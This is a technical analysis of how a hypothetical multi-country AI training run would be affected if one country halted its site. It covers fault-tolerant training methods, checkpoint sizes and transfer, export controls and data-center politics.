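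The head of NextEra, the largest utility in the United States, said that some locations could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run to see whether a company could avoid having to find that much power at one site. The run would use spare capacity near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, with 300 to 800 megawatts available from each. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect the sites.

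The imagined model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that increasing the batch size beyond 1.1 billion tokens would help little, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, it must complete a step every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second per step for the exchange between sites. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take only about five days longer.

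Sending the data takes up most of the quarter-second. At 2 bytes per weight, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (1 petabit is 1,000 terabits), which a link of 6 petabits per second carries in 0.19 seconds. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel through the whole network, for a total of about 0.22 seconds. Because the sites exchange gradients at every step, the developer avoids the possible loss of quality that comes with DiLoCo.

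Epoch AI finds that a link that fast would cost little compared with the buildings and servers. Laying the fiber along highways would cost about $290 million and the switches about $120 million, while the buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion.

These costs don't apply to a run that crosses an ocean, because the design assumes trenches beside roads, at about $53,000 per kilometer, and all 23 sites are in one country. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, can carry 200 terabits per second, one-thirtieth of what a single link in the design needs. The example run has a smaller model and longer steps, so exchanging gradients at every step would take about 1% of MAREA's capacity. A company could therefore run the example over existing cables if it could lease enough capacity on them, but a synchronous 10-gigawatt run would have to stay on land or use a low-communication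 method.

Epoch AI gives other reasons to spread training across sites. In the United States, requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. A company with several smaller sites can also add more later.

However, every long link adds a possible point of failure, and using several sites makes saving and scheduling the work more complicated. A single campus also lets the developer adopt future training methods that need constant communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to turn to distant ones when they run out of power, probably for runs above 10 gigawatts. One large campus could easily handle the example run, so its developer would need a reason other than size to use three countries.

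### Why the sites might be abroad

A local power shortage is a reason to use several sites, but they could all be in the same country. Local opposition is one reason to build abroad. American voters backed limits in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures on data centers decided by November 20, 2026, according to Ballotpedia figures in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Some foreign governments are also offering land, money and electricity.

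The largest project of this kind is in Abu Dhabi. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) describes a campus planned for 5 gigawatts that will include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42. That cluster would be larger than any of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design. By the estimate Epoch AI used for Bitcoin, a gigawatt is enough for a run several times the size of Grok 4. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain aims for more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, though its latest project with Nvidia is only 84 megawatts.

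Google is preparing two sites in northern Finland, at Muhos and Kajaani. India has a data center pipeline of nearly $160 billion, according to Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat*, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all expanding there.

It is less clear how much of this capacity the companies intend for training. The usual reasons for building abroad mostly concern serving finished models and other online services to users. Outlook India mentions shorter delays for nearby customers and compliance with local rules, and IBTimes UK also cites laws that require companies to store data in the country. Training needs none of these, since it has no customers waiting for an answer. Much of the planned capacity in India is probably for cloud services. A gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi is harder to explain by local demand alone, but it could serve users across a wide region.

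A site's intended use may not limit its actual use much. A site built to serve users could join a reinforcement learning run without new equipment, because generating attempts is nearly the same work as answering users. The company could switch it over at night, when fewer people are using its models. If the site in C worked this way, C's government might have approved it as a cloud data center and not know it was taking part in training.

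### Security and export conditions

Someone could steal the model from any site that holds a full copy, so each extra site adds a risk. A developer may trust its own guards and staff at home more than an operator's abroad, and its government may too. The National reports that the United Arab Emirates was among nine American partners that pledged in November 2026 to safeguard sensitive AI technology. One business professor told the newspaper that investing in extremely safe data centers could give the Emirates an advantage.

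The United States also controls where its chips go and, increasingly, who uses them. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip sales by renting the chips in a third country (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

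Under the rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide computing above a threshold to a company based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, far fewer than any frontier run uses.

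A developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among several sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that train one model in sync would almost certainly be counted together. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that if a foreign data center later begins to provide the restricted computing, its owner or operator must obtain authorization, even if the chips were installed before the rule.

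The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States, subject to monthly reports. If the developer in the example is American and C is Malaysia, it can still equip the site. If the developer is Chinese and B and C use American chips, the rule treats the two linked sites as one, and the suppliers would need a license. Stricter rules may follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to add further chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

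### President Trump's statement of November 20

Four days after the Commerce Department filed the rule, President Donald Trump went much further, saying at a White House news conference that American companies would not be allowed to build data centers in other countries. He then said that they could, but would face "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that he said his administration would not let a planned data center in Finland proceed. He argued that China would otherwise take the data centers. He also said that he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan, and Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, note that he gave no details of how he would enforce it.

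The statement had not become policy by late November, and The National still called it a threat on November 26. Trump did not specify a tax rate, start date or legal authority. IBTimes UK notes that the power to tax belongs to Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and that using existing presidential powers would raise questions about their scope. Some coverage has confused the proposed tax with the export rule. Perfil's *RDC*, for instance, describes a possible tax on data centers in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, all of which are on the rule's list of countries that need licenses.

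Even without a law behind it, the threat may influence decisions, because a company choosing where to put a building it will use for decades has to consider what a future tax might cost. Trump was talking about construction, and he didn't distinguish between data centers for training and those for serving users. He also didn't say whether a company could rent computing from a foreign operator, as many developers already do from domestic ones.

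Both the US and Finnish governments have objected to Google's plans in Finland. Trump said in September that he didn't like them, according to Kaleva's *Trump* (2026). The United States has threatened Google with a tax that doesn't yet exist. In October, Finnish authorities ordered Google to stop environmentally significant preparatory work at both sites until it completes environmental assessments, as reported in All Things Nordic's *Finland Halts Work on Two Google Data Centres Over Environmental Concerns* (2026). The order applied ordinary environmental law to work on Finnish territory.

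## What happens to the run when one site stops

On day 40, the chips in B stop. In some designs, this stops the chips in A and C until an engineer restarts the job. In others, the chips in A and C pause briefly or keep running.

Nobody has published a test in which a government removed a site from a large run, so the evidence comes from engineers dealing with broken hardware. Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes on about 100,000 chips. The comparison is useful because a seized site and a crashed site both stop responding. But a hardware fault usually takes out a few percent of a run, and staff soon repair or replace the machine, whereas B supplies 30% of the computing and may never come back.

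### Rigid synchronous training

In a rigid synchronous run, all the chips wait for one another at every step, and the program fixes the list of participants when the job starts. If B stops, the chips in A and C wait for its gradients until they reach a time limit, and then the job fails everywhere. Operators usually restart the whole job from the last checkpoint, with spare machines replacing the broken ones.

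*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that such restarts take up to ten minutes on 98,000 chips. Reopening the connections between chips takes about 200 seconds of that, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 chips. The first training step after a restart can also last several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each one stops work for ten, the chips do useful work for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

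The ten-minute figure applies only if replacements are standing by. Nothing can replace B at short notice, so the developer would have to change the job before restarting it. A and C would split the 20 million tokens in each step 5 to 2, with about 14.3 million going to A and 5.7 million to C. If each site holds a full copy of the model, engineers who had prepared for this could probably make the change within hours. They may not need a copy from disk, because the chips in A and C may still have the latest weights in memory. Google recovered its first Gemini models from weights in memory, in a run that also covered several data centers. According to *Gemini* (2023), the method raised goodput, the share of computing time spent on useful training steps, from 85% to 97%.

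Under the rigid design, training does not resume until somebody restarts it. An order that forbids work only in B would therefore also stop A and C for a while.

### Elastic training

An elastic run drops the chips that stop and continues on the rest. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way, on several groups of 8,960 chips. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, and each time the system removed the affected "slice" of chips and reconfigured the others. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, states that each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more without elasticity. Training then continued at about 97% of full speed until the slice came back.

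That figure implies that a slice was about 3% of the run's chips, a tenth of B's share. The method also failed sometimes. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and Google attributes the rest about equally to elastic reconfigurations and to rare cases in which elasticity didn't work. In a 100-day run, those failures would take up more than three days. Google doesn't describe them, but the sudden loss of 30% of the chips could plausibly be one.

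Meta's method, FT-HSDP, treats each full copy of the model, or replica, as the unit that can fail. If one replica disappears, the others time out after 60 seconds, use a small coordination service to determine which replicas are still healthy, and redo any unfinished step without the missing one. When a replica returns, it copies the current state from a healthy one while the rest train the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step and receives the same update as the others, so it has caught up by the end of the step.

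Salpekar and colleagues tested FT-HSDP once at full scale, on 98,000 chips in four buildings. The chips formed 12 replicas of a model with several trillion parameters. When the researchers killed one replica, the whole run stalled for about three minutes and then continued with 11, each chip working as fast as before. When the replica rejoined, the run stalled for another 100 seconds. They count about three minutes of stalling in total, apparently because they had found ways to remove 90 seconds of the delay. On that basis, they calculate the effective training time as

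(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

In each 18-minute cycle, the run spends eight minutes with 12 replicas, seven with 11, and three stalled. (The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, evidently by mistake.) With the measured stall times, the result would be about 72%. The improvement from 44% to 80% is therefore a projection from one short test, though even 72% would be a large gain.

The killed replica was about 8% of the run and soon returned. For longer absences, the best evidence comes from smaller tests on 256 chips, using mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters. Salpekar and colleagues began removing replicas after 200 billion of 500 billion training tokens, or 40% of the way through, which is also when B issues its order. In the harshest setting, three replicas were absent for 4,000 steps at a time, twice in every 11,000 steps. The prediction error fluctuated when replicas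 left, but over the whole run the researchers saw no clear difference from undisturbed training on the same number of tokens. They don't give the total number of replicas, so it is unclear what share of the computing was missing.

They also suggest correcting for the smaller amount of data in each step by multiplying the step size by the square root of the share of replicas still working. If A and C kept their old workloads and nobody took over B's, the factor would be √0.7, or about 0.84.

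### Decoupled DiLoCo

An elastic run still pauses, because the chips need a new list of participants before they can finish the step. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a method that avoids this pause by letting each group of chips train without waiting for the others.

1. The developer divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model, as in DiLoCo.
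2. After every step, a learner reports to the synchronizer how many steps and tokens it has completed, and goes straight on to the next step.
3. The synchronizer merges one fragment of the model at a time, 24 in all. It waits until a quorum of K learners has reported, allows a short grace period for latecomers if there is time, and fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported.
4. It averages the changes those learners have made. A missing learner has a weight of zero.
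5. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment back to the learners, which overwrite their own version.

The weight of a learner that has reported is

tokens × (tokens / steps)

This formula gives large learners disproportionate influence. If each site in the example were one learner, A would supply 50% of the computing but have about two thirds of the influence. The developer could avoid this by forming ten equal learners, five in A, three in B and two in C, each with a weight of 10%. When B's site stops, the synchronizer sets the weights of its three learners to zero and raises the other seven to one seventh each. Training continues in A and C without a restart.

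Losing learners could still change the size of the updates. The team found that the changes from different learners point in nearly perpendicular directions. If each of M learners produces a change of length R, the plain average has a length of only about R/√M. Going from ten learners to seven would make each update about 20% longer, even though the developer tuned the outer optimizer for ten. For most of the model, the team avoids this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, so the length doesn't depend on the number of learners.

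Whether B's order stops the run depends on K, the number of learners that must report before the synchronizer merges their work. If K is 8 and the order leaves fewer than eight of the ten learners running, those learners would keep training, but the synchronizer would never merge their work. If K is 1, as in most of the team's tests, merging can continue with any one learner. A low K can harm the model if the synchronizer merges too soon. In a test with eight learners of unequal speed, lowering K from 8 to 1 cut the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period raised it to 37.0.

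A learner that returns after a short absence resumes training and receives the missed updates as usual. After a long absence, it first copies the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner. It stores the updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards, so the other learners don't have to wait. If B lifted its order after a month, its site could rejoin this way, but the new copy would have to cross the border from A or C.

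#### What the team simulated and what it ran

The main goodput results come from a simulation in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds.

| Simulated goodput | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid synchronous | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic synchronous | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |

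At 1.2 million chips, the elastic run stood still 41% of the time, while some part of the decoupled run was always training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the decoupled run's 88% with the rigid design's 27%. The elastic run's 58% is a fairer comparison, since Google already uses elastic training.

The benchmark scores come from real models, which the team trained on roughly a thousand chips while imposing failures from the simulation. A dense model of 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens with ordinary data parallelism and no failures, averaged 70.1 on text tasks and 58.7 on image tasks. A model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo at the failure rate simulated for 1.2 million chips averaged 69.8 and 58.6. Mixture-of-experts results were just as close. The dense models differed more after a light round of post-training,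 when the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower on a test of knowledge (18.3 versus 21.4) but higher on mathematics problems (28.7 versus 23.8).

The team's experiments with borrowed chips are closer to the removal of a site, because whole learners joined and left. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and added others from time to time, to imitate chips that are free only at certain hours. In the most extreme version, the number of learners rose to 16 and then fell back to four, a loss of three quarters of the computing. The model scored 60.7 on text tasks, compared with 60.6 for one trained on four learners throughout, and training took 62% as long. This suggests that a run can lose far more than B's 30% without harming the model, at least at this size. But the team planned the departures, and the four permanent learners never left.

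The 12-billion-parameter run had three learners in the western United States, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest, with 2 to 5 Gb/s between regions. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth. The reported results concern speed, so they don't show what would happen if a whole region dropped out. Douillard reports that in tests with artificial failures, training continued after entire learners were lost.

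### When only B holds part of the model

All the designs so far leave complete copies of the model in A and C. If the developer instead divided a 108-layer model among the sites in proportion to their computing power, A would have 54 layers, B the middle 32 and C 22. A and C couldn't complete a training step without B's layers, so losing B would stop training even if the remaining sites formed a quorum.

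To continue, the developer must load B's layers from a saved copy, divide the model again between A (about 77 layers) and C (about 31), and restart. The same applies if the developer sharded the model over all three sites without keeping a second set of pieces, because B's chips would then hold the run's only copy of about 30% of the weights and optimizer state.

Researchers have built systems that repair a broken pipeline automatically. Salpekar and colleagues mention Oobleck, ReCycle and Bamboo. Oobleck and ReCycle rebuild pipelines after a failure, but they rely on other pipelines that hold the same layers, and the example run has only one pipeline. Bamboo does some of the computing twice, which makes it slower even when nothing breaks. Salpekar and colleagues caution that this work hasn't dealt with the long delays and limited bandwidth between data centers.

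### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on B's job. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the trainer, which updates the model, from the machines that generate attempts and the programs that manage them. If a generating machine fails, the others take over its requests and training continues. If the trainer fails, updates stop, but the generating machines can keep producing attempts. If a management program fails, the whole task restarts. Chen and colleagues built a system that restarts only the failed trainer or generating machine. With one trainer failure every ten steps, their chips did useful work more than 80% of the time, compared with 60% when each failure restarted the whole task.

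Suppose A is the trainer and B and C generate attempts, with B doing 60% of the generating. If B stops and the trainer has to wait for attempts, the run slows to 40% of its former speed. The developer could move some of A's chips to generating and get back to 70% at best. So a run that can continue without B can still slow down by more than B's share of the computing until the developer rebalances it.

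If B's site stopped, its unfinished attempts would also be lost. When a model is learning to use a computer, each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs, so another site can't continue an attempt from the text alone. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of nearly eight minutes for such attempts. The system it describes saves each sandbox with the matching text, but the paper doesn't cover cases where the saved copies are lost too. The damage from a single halt is small because the developer can start those attempts over.

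The loss is more serious if B is the trainer. A and C have recent weights but no optimizer state, and they would be generating attempts from a model that no longer improves. One of them would have to become the trainer. Chen and colleagues let generating machines replace failed trainer machines, but only if both are in the same data center and of the same type. Developers sometimes choose different hardware for the two jobs. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with training chips in one data center and chips better suited to generating in another.

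The table sets out what happens in A and C under each design when B stops.

| Design | What happens in A and C | What continuing requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid synchronous, full copy at each site | Training stops within minutes | A new division of the data and a restart | Restarts at Meta, with spare machines ready |
| Elastic synchronous, full copy at each site | Training pauses for seconds or minutes, then continues | Nothing, if the reconfiguration works | Gemini 2.5 and one Meta test, with 3% to 8% of chips missing |
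| DiLoCo without a quorum | Sites train alone until the next exchange, then wait | A restart without B | The published algorithms |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Training continues without a pause | Enough learners for the quorum | Small real models with simulated failures |
| Layers or unreplicated shards in B | Training stops at once | Loading B's part, dividing the model again and restarting | Follows from the design |
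| Reinforcement learning, B generates attempts | Training continues with fewer attempts | Nothing, though rebalancing helps | Tests on at most 256 chips |
| Reinforcement learning, B updates the model | Updates stop, and generating continues for a while | A new trainer with suitable chips and a saved copy | Trainer restarts within one cluster |

### What else may have been in B

The table assumes that B had only training chips, but a few ordinary servers there could matter more to the run than all of those chips.

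In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchronizer that merges the learners' work runs on ordinary processors and has one part for each learner. Decoupled DiLoCo assumes that when a learner disappears, its part of the synchronizer stays in service. That is reasonable when a training chip breaks, but a government that closes a building would shut down both the learner and its part of the synchronizer if both were inside. The developer could avoid this by running the whole synchronizer in country A, but an order from A would then stop the merging everywhere.

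The job controller can also be a single point of failure. One Python program coordinated all the chips in the Gemini 2.5 run. If that program were in B, stopping B would stop the whole run, however elastic the rest of the system was. Coordination services like the one Meta uses normally run on several machines and need a majority of them to keep working. With one machine in each country, such a service would survive the loss of any one machine.

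Most runs over the internet also keep a central point that a halt order could target. In grail, a reinforcement learning network, all coordination passes through shared cloud storage (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026). In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, the machines that generated attempts had to query a hosted counter to find out which step needed more attempts (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025).

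The training data is easier to replace. Meta's program gives each replica its own data and makes a returning replica resume where it stopped, so the run uses every batch once. If a replica never returns, its share goes unused until someone reassigns it. B's site still had about 3.1 trillion tokens to process, which would take up 12 TB. The developer can easily send that much to A and C if it has a copy outside B.

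Finally, a long run needs people to find and fix faults. In an earlier run on about 32,000 chips, Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In the Gemini 2.5 run, about 4.5% of the steps were replays or rollbacks while staff debugged the model. The run in A and C might continue unattended for a while, but if the engineers who understand it work in B and have to stop, the next difficult fault could end it.

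### If the link fails but the sites keep working

B's officials might cut the site's network connection and leave the chips running, or a ship's anchor might break a cable. All three sites could still compute, but B's site could no longer exchange updates with the others. The Google team compares this with a known problem in distributed databases. When a network splits, a system can keep all its copies identical or keep working on both sides, but not both. Rigid training stops to keep the copies identical, while Decoupled DiLoCo keeps working and lets them differ.

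For A and C, the result is the same as if B had halted. B's learners would also keep training, because they never wait for the synchronizer. They would start from almost the same day-40 weights as A and C but learn from different data, so the two sets of weights would grow further apart.

If the link came back within minutes, the synchronizer could resynchronize B's learners through ordinary updates. The original DiLoCo tests merged copies that had trained alone for up to 1,000 steps, which would take less than three hours in the example. They provide no evidence about merging copies after days or weeks. After a break that long, the recovery procedure would overwrite B's copy of the model with the current one from A or C, discarding the work B had done alone.

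Someone in B could also set up a second synchronizer and deliberately continue the run. With 30% of the computing power, B's site would need 200 days to finish the work that all the sites together would have done in the remaining 60. Cutting the link would then have turned one run into two, and the developer would not control B's run if B's government had taken over the site. A coordination service that requires a majority reduces this risk, because B's side could not form one without the machines in A and C and would stop unless someone changed the program.

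### How long the remaining work takes

If a run has R days of work left at full speed and loses a fraction f of its computing, the remaining sites need

R / (1 − f)

days to finish. On day 40, R is 60. Without B, the run has 70% of its speed, and 60/0.7 is about 86 days. The table gives the result for the loss of each site.

| Site lost on day 40 | Speed left | Days to finish | Finishing day | Delay |
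|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 75 | 115 | 15 days |
| B | 70% | 86 | 126 | 26 days |
| A | 50% | 120 | 160 | 60 days |

These figures assume that the order stays in force until the run ends, that the developer adds no chips, and that the law allows the other sites to continue. They also assume that the final model still needs the same number of tokens, that the link between the remaining sites does not run through the lost one, and that the synchronizer, controller, data and staff are elsewhere or are quickly replaced.

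The remaining sites also need enough memory. Weights, gradients and optimizer state commonly take about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 TB for the example model. If the model is dense and the chips work as fast as in Meta's test, the whole run needs about 27,000 of them. C, the smallest site, would have around 5,300 chips with 80 GB each. That is more than 400 TB, enough to hold the model many times over with room for activations. Memory could be tight for a mixture-of-experts model of the same size, which needs far fewer chips for the same number of tokens. If each token used a twentieth of the weights, C would have about 270 chips with 21 TB of memory, and the model would fill most of it.

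The developer can continue with the old batch size or a smaller one. If it keeps 20 million tokens per step, A and C need 14.3 seconds per step instead of 10. If A and C keep their old workloads, a step still takes 10 seconds but covers only 14 million tokens, so the run needs more steps. Both choices take 86 days.

The pauses in the different designs are short compared with the 26-day delay. If engineers needed a whole day to reorganize a rigid run, it would finish on day 127 instead of day 126. The delay depends far more on the computing that B took away than on the design, which mainly determines whether training continues by default while the developer's lawyers read the order.

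The developer could shorten the delay by adding chips. To finish on day 100, it would have to expand A and C by 43% immediately, which is unlikely without spare capacity nearby. It could also stop on day 100 with 82% of the planned computing done and accept a somewhat weaker model.

A later order would cause less delay. If it came on day 90, only ten days of work would remain, and A and C could finish it in a little over 14 days.

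## What a checkpoint contains and where the copies are

The estimate that A and C need 86 days to finish assumes they can get a complete, recent copy of the model. Chips lose whatever is in their memory when the power goes off, so after a sudden halt B's site has only what it had already written to disk. What A and C have depends on how the developer divided the run and where it keeps its checkpoints.

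### What is in the files

Training programs usually compute with weights rounded to 16 bits and keep a second copy at 32 bits, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists everything in a checkpoint made with the Allen Institute for AI's training program: the 32-bit weights, the optimizer state (two averages per weight with Adam, a common training algorithm) and a little bookkeeping. The program recreates the 16-bit weights after loading the checkpoint. The format described in *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) saves the 16-bit weights as well. The table gives the sizes for the example model of 1 trillion weights.

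| Item | Size | Needed to use the model? | What a resumed run risks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | Yes, or the 32-bit copy | Nothing, if the 32-bit copy survives |
| 32-bit weights | 4 TB | No, if the 16-bit copy survives | Losing some very small recent changes |
| Adam's two averages | 8 TB | No | Unstable first steps |
| Position in the data | Tiny | No | Repeating or skipping text |
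| State of the random number generators | Tiny | No | Not reproducing the original run exactly |
| Configuration | Tiny | Only the description of the model's structure | Wrong settings, such as the step size |

Using the model requires one copy of the weights, a description of the model's structure, and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. Everything else in the checkpoint only helps training resume well.

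Researchers disagree about how much the 8 TB of averages matters. Adam changes each weight by the rule

w_new = w_old − η × m / (√v + ε)

where m is the average of recent gradients, v is the average of their squares and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If m and v start again from nothing, the first updates depend on only a few batches. Sun and colleagues warn of large spikes when training resumes this way, and Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, write that a program cannot omit this state if it is to restart successfully.

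Experiments suggest that losing the averages does only temporary harm. Companies that publish their models' weights rarely include the averages, yet other developers continue to train those models. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) trained a 405-million-parameter model on 40 billion more tokens, once with its saved averages and once after discarding them, and the final losses were about the same. The old averages also fade quickly. At the usual settings, each step keeps 90% of the old m and 95% of the old v, so less than 1% of either remains after 100 steps, or 17 minutes in the example run.

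The tested model was about 2,500 times smaller than the example model, and a large model might not recover from a bad start so easily. But engineers can reduce the risk by starting with very small steps. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) calls importing a checkpoint without Adam's averages a common workflow, and it raised the step size gradually over 250 steps after such an import. So deleting the averages but leaving the weights would probably be a weak way to enforce a halt.

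### Size and transfer time

Tao and colleagues measured a checkpoint of a 167-billion-parameter model at 2.0 TB, or 12 bytes per weight. Sun and colleagues put a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which is 14 bytes per weight. A full checkpoint of the example model would thus take up 12 to 14 TB. (The 16 TB that the model needs in memory during training includes gradients, which these checkpoints leave out.)

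At 5 gigabits per second, the 2 TB of weights take 53 minutes to move and a 14 TB checkpoint takes a little over six hours. At 100 gigabits per second, the weights take less than three minutes and the full checkpoint takes about 19 minutes. These times assume that the storage at both ends can keep up and that nothing else is using the link.

Any link fast enough for low-communication training can therefore carry the whole checkpoint within hours. If B's government gave the developer a day's notice, the developer could copy it to another country before the order took effect. The developer could also do this without the link, since 14 TB fits on a single large hard drive.

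### Where each design puts the copies

The developer's choice of how to divide the work also determines which countries have a usable model on day 40.

| Division of the work | What B's site has in memory | Whole model outside B |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism or DiLoCo, full copy at each site | The whole model and its optimizer state | In A and C |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Three whole models, one for each learner | In A and C, and at the synchronizer |
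| Sharding over all three sites | About 30% of the model | Only in storage |
| Pipeline over all three sites | 32 of the 108 layers | Only in storage |
| Reinforcement learning, B generates attempts | All the weights, perhaps slightly old, without optimizer state | At the trainer |

When each site holds full copies, a run may have far more than three copies in total. For Meta's largest runs, Salpekar and colleagues chose 10 to 20 replicas. If the example run had 12, three or four would be in B. Decoupled DiLoCo adds another set, because after every step the program copies each learner's new weights into the ordinary memory of the machines that house its chips. This lets the synchronizer fetch a fragment while training continues.

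The synchronizer stores the common weights and the outer optimizer's momentum, each at 4 bytes per weight, for a total of 8 TB. It doesn't store the Adam averages, but the weights alone are enough to run the model. If the synchronizer were in a fourth country, D, that country would have a complete copy of the model.

Sharding protects the model less than the 30% figure suggests. The whole model passes through every site during each step, so someone who controlled the software in B could in principle keep the pieces and assemble them. This wouldn't work with a pipeline, because B's site never receives the other sites' layers.

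When no site has the whole model, the backups in storage are the only complete copy. Each chip usually saves its own fragment of the optimizer state. According to Sun and colleagues, programs typically write the weights as one consolidated file, so that people can use the model at any time. Meta's program saves to remote storage, and because its replicas are identical, only one has to write the weights and optimizer state. Salpekar and colleagues don't say where the storage is, and the method doesn't require it to be near the chips. A developer might keep its backups in A, or rent space from a cloud company in country D, whose law could then apply to them. If it kept a pipeline run's only backups in B, B's order could end the run, because A and C would have no other source for the missing 32 layers.

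### A snapshot of sites at different steps

In a synchronous run, every site can save at the end of the same step, so the saved parts will match. The chips don't have to stop for long. Maurya and colleagues point out that weights and optimizer state stay unchanged during the forward and backward passes, so a program can copy them in the background until the next update.

Decoupled DiLoCo has no common step, since its learners train at their own speeds. If each learner and the synchronizer saved independently, their files might be inconsistent. Suppose the synchronizer saves its state just before it makes update 900, and a learner in C saves a minute later, after receiving that update. If the run restarts from these files, C's learner will contain an update that is missing from the synchronizer's state. The developer would have to search for older files that agree, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for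 Resilient Distributed Pre-training* warns that the search can lead back to the start of training.

A set of saved states is consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent in the sender's saved state. Google's program achieves this with a version of a method that computer scientists Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985.

1. At a fixed interval, the synchronizer saves the common weights and its outer optimizer state, then goes on merging.
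2. Every message carries a set of step counts, one for each participant. The synchronizer's new count acts as a marker that a snapshot has begun.
3. When a learner receives the marker, it saves its own weights and optimizer state and continues training.
4. The learner's next message returns the marker to the synchronizer.
5. Some messages may have left a learner before it saved but reached the synchronizer after the synchronizer saved. The synchronizer adds them to the snapshot and, after a restart, processes them as if they had just arrived.
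6. The snapshot is complete when every working learner has returned the marker.

In the example, the message with update 900 would also carry the marker, so C's learner would save before applying the update, and the two files would agree.

If B's site stopped during a snapshot, the synchronizer would leave out B's three learners and complete the snapshot with the other seven. After a restart, B's learners would copy their state from a healthy learner. If the synchronizer were in B, the unfinished snapshot would be useless and the developer would need the previous one.

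Each participant writes to its own directory. With ten learners at 12 TB each and 8 TB for the synchronizer, one snapshot of the example run would come to about 128 TB. A developer needs only one learner's 12 TB to continue, because it contains a whole model with its Adam averages.

### What an abrupt shutdown loses

Meta's program saves the weights and optimizer state every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. It records the position in the data at every step, because that file is very small. Saving everything more often can slow training. Sun and colleagues cite measurements in which checkpointing took 12% of training time, and as much as 43% in some cases.

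If the example run saved every 33 minutes and all three sites lost power without warning, the developer would lose at most 33 minutes of work out of 100 days. If only B stopped, the loss would depend on the design. A synchronous run with full copies in A and C would lose only the unfinished step. Under DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges, B's site could lose up to 83 minutes of its own training, or about 25 minutes of the whole run's work. A pipeline would have to restart from the last complete save.

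A and C still have the latest versions of their layers, so the developer may be able to avoid going back by combining them with an older copy of B's. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a system that does this after a failure, taking each layer's newest saved version together with its optimizer state. Sun and colleagues tested a similar method on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, joining the odd layers of one checkpoint to the even layers of the next. Training resumed and ended with the same loss as an undisturbed run, though scores on one medical test fell by two or three points.

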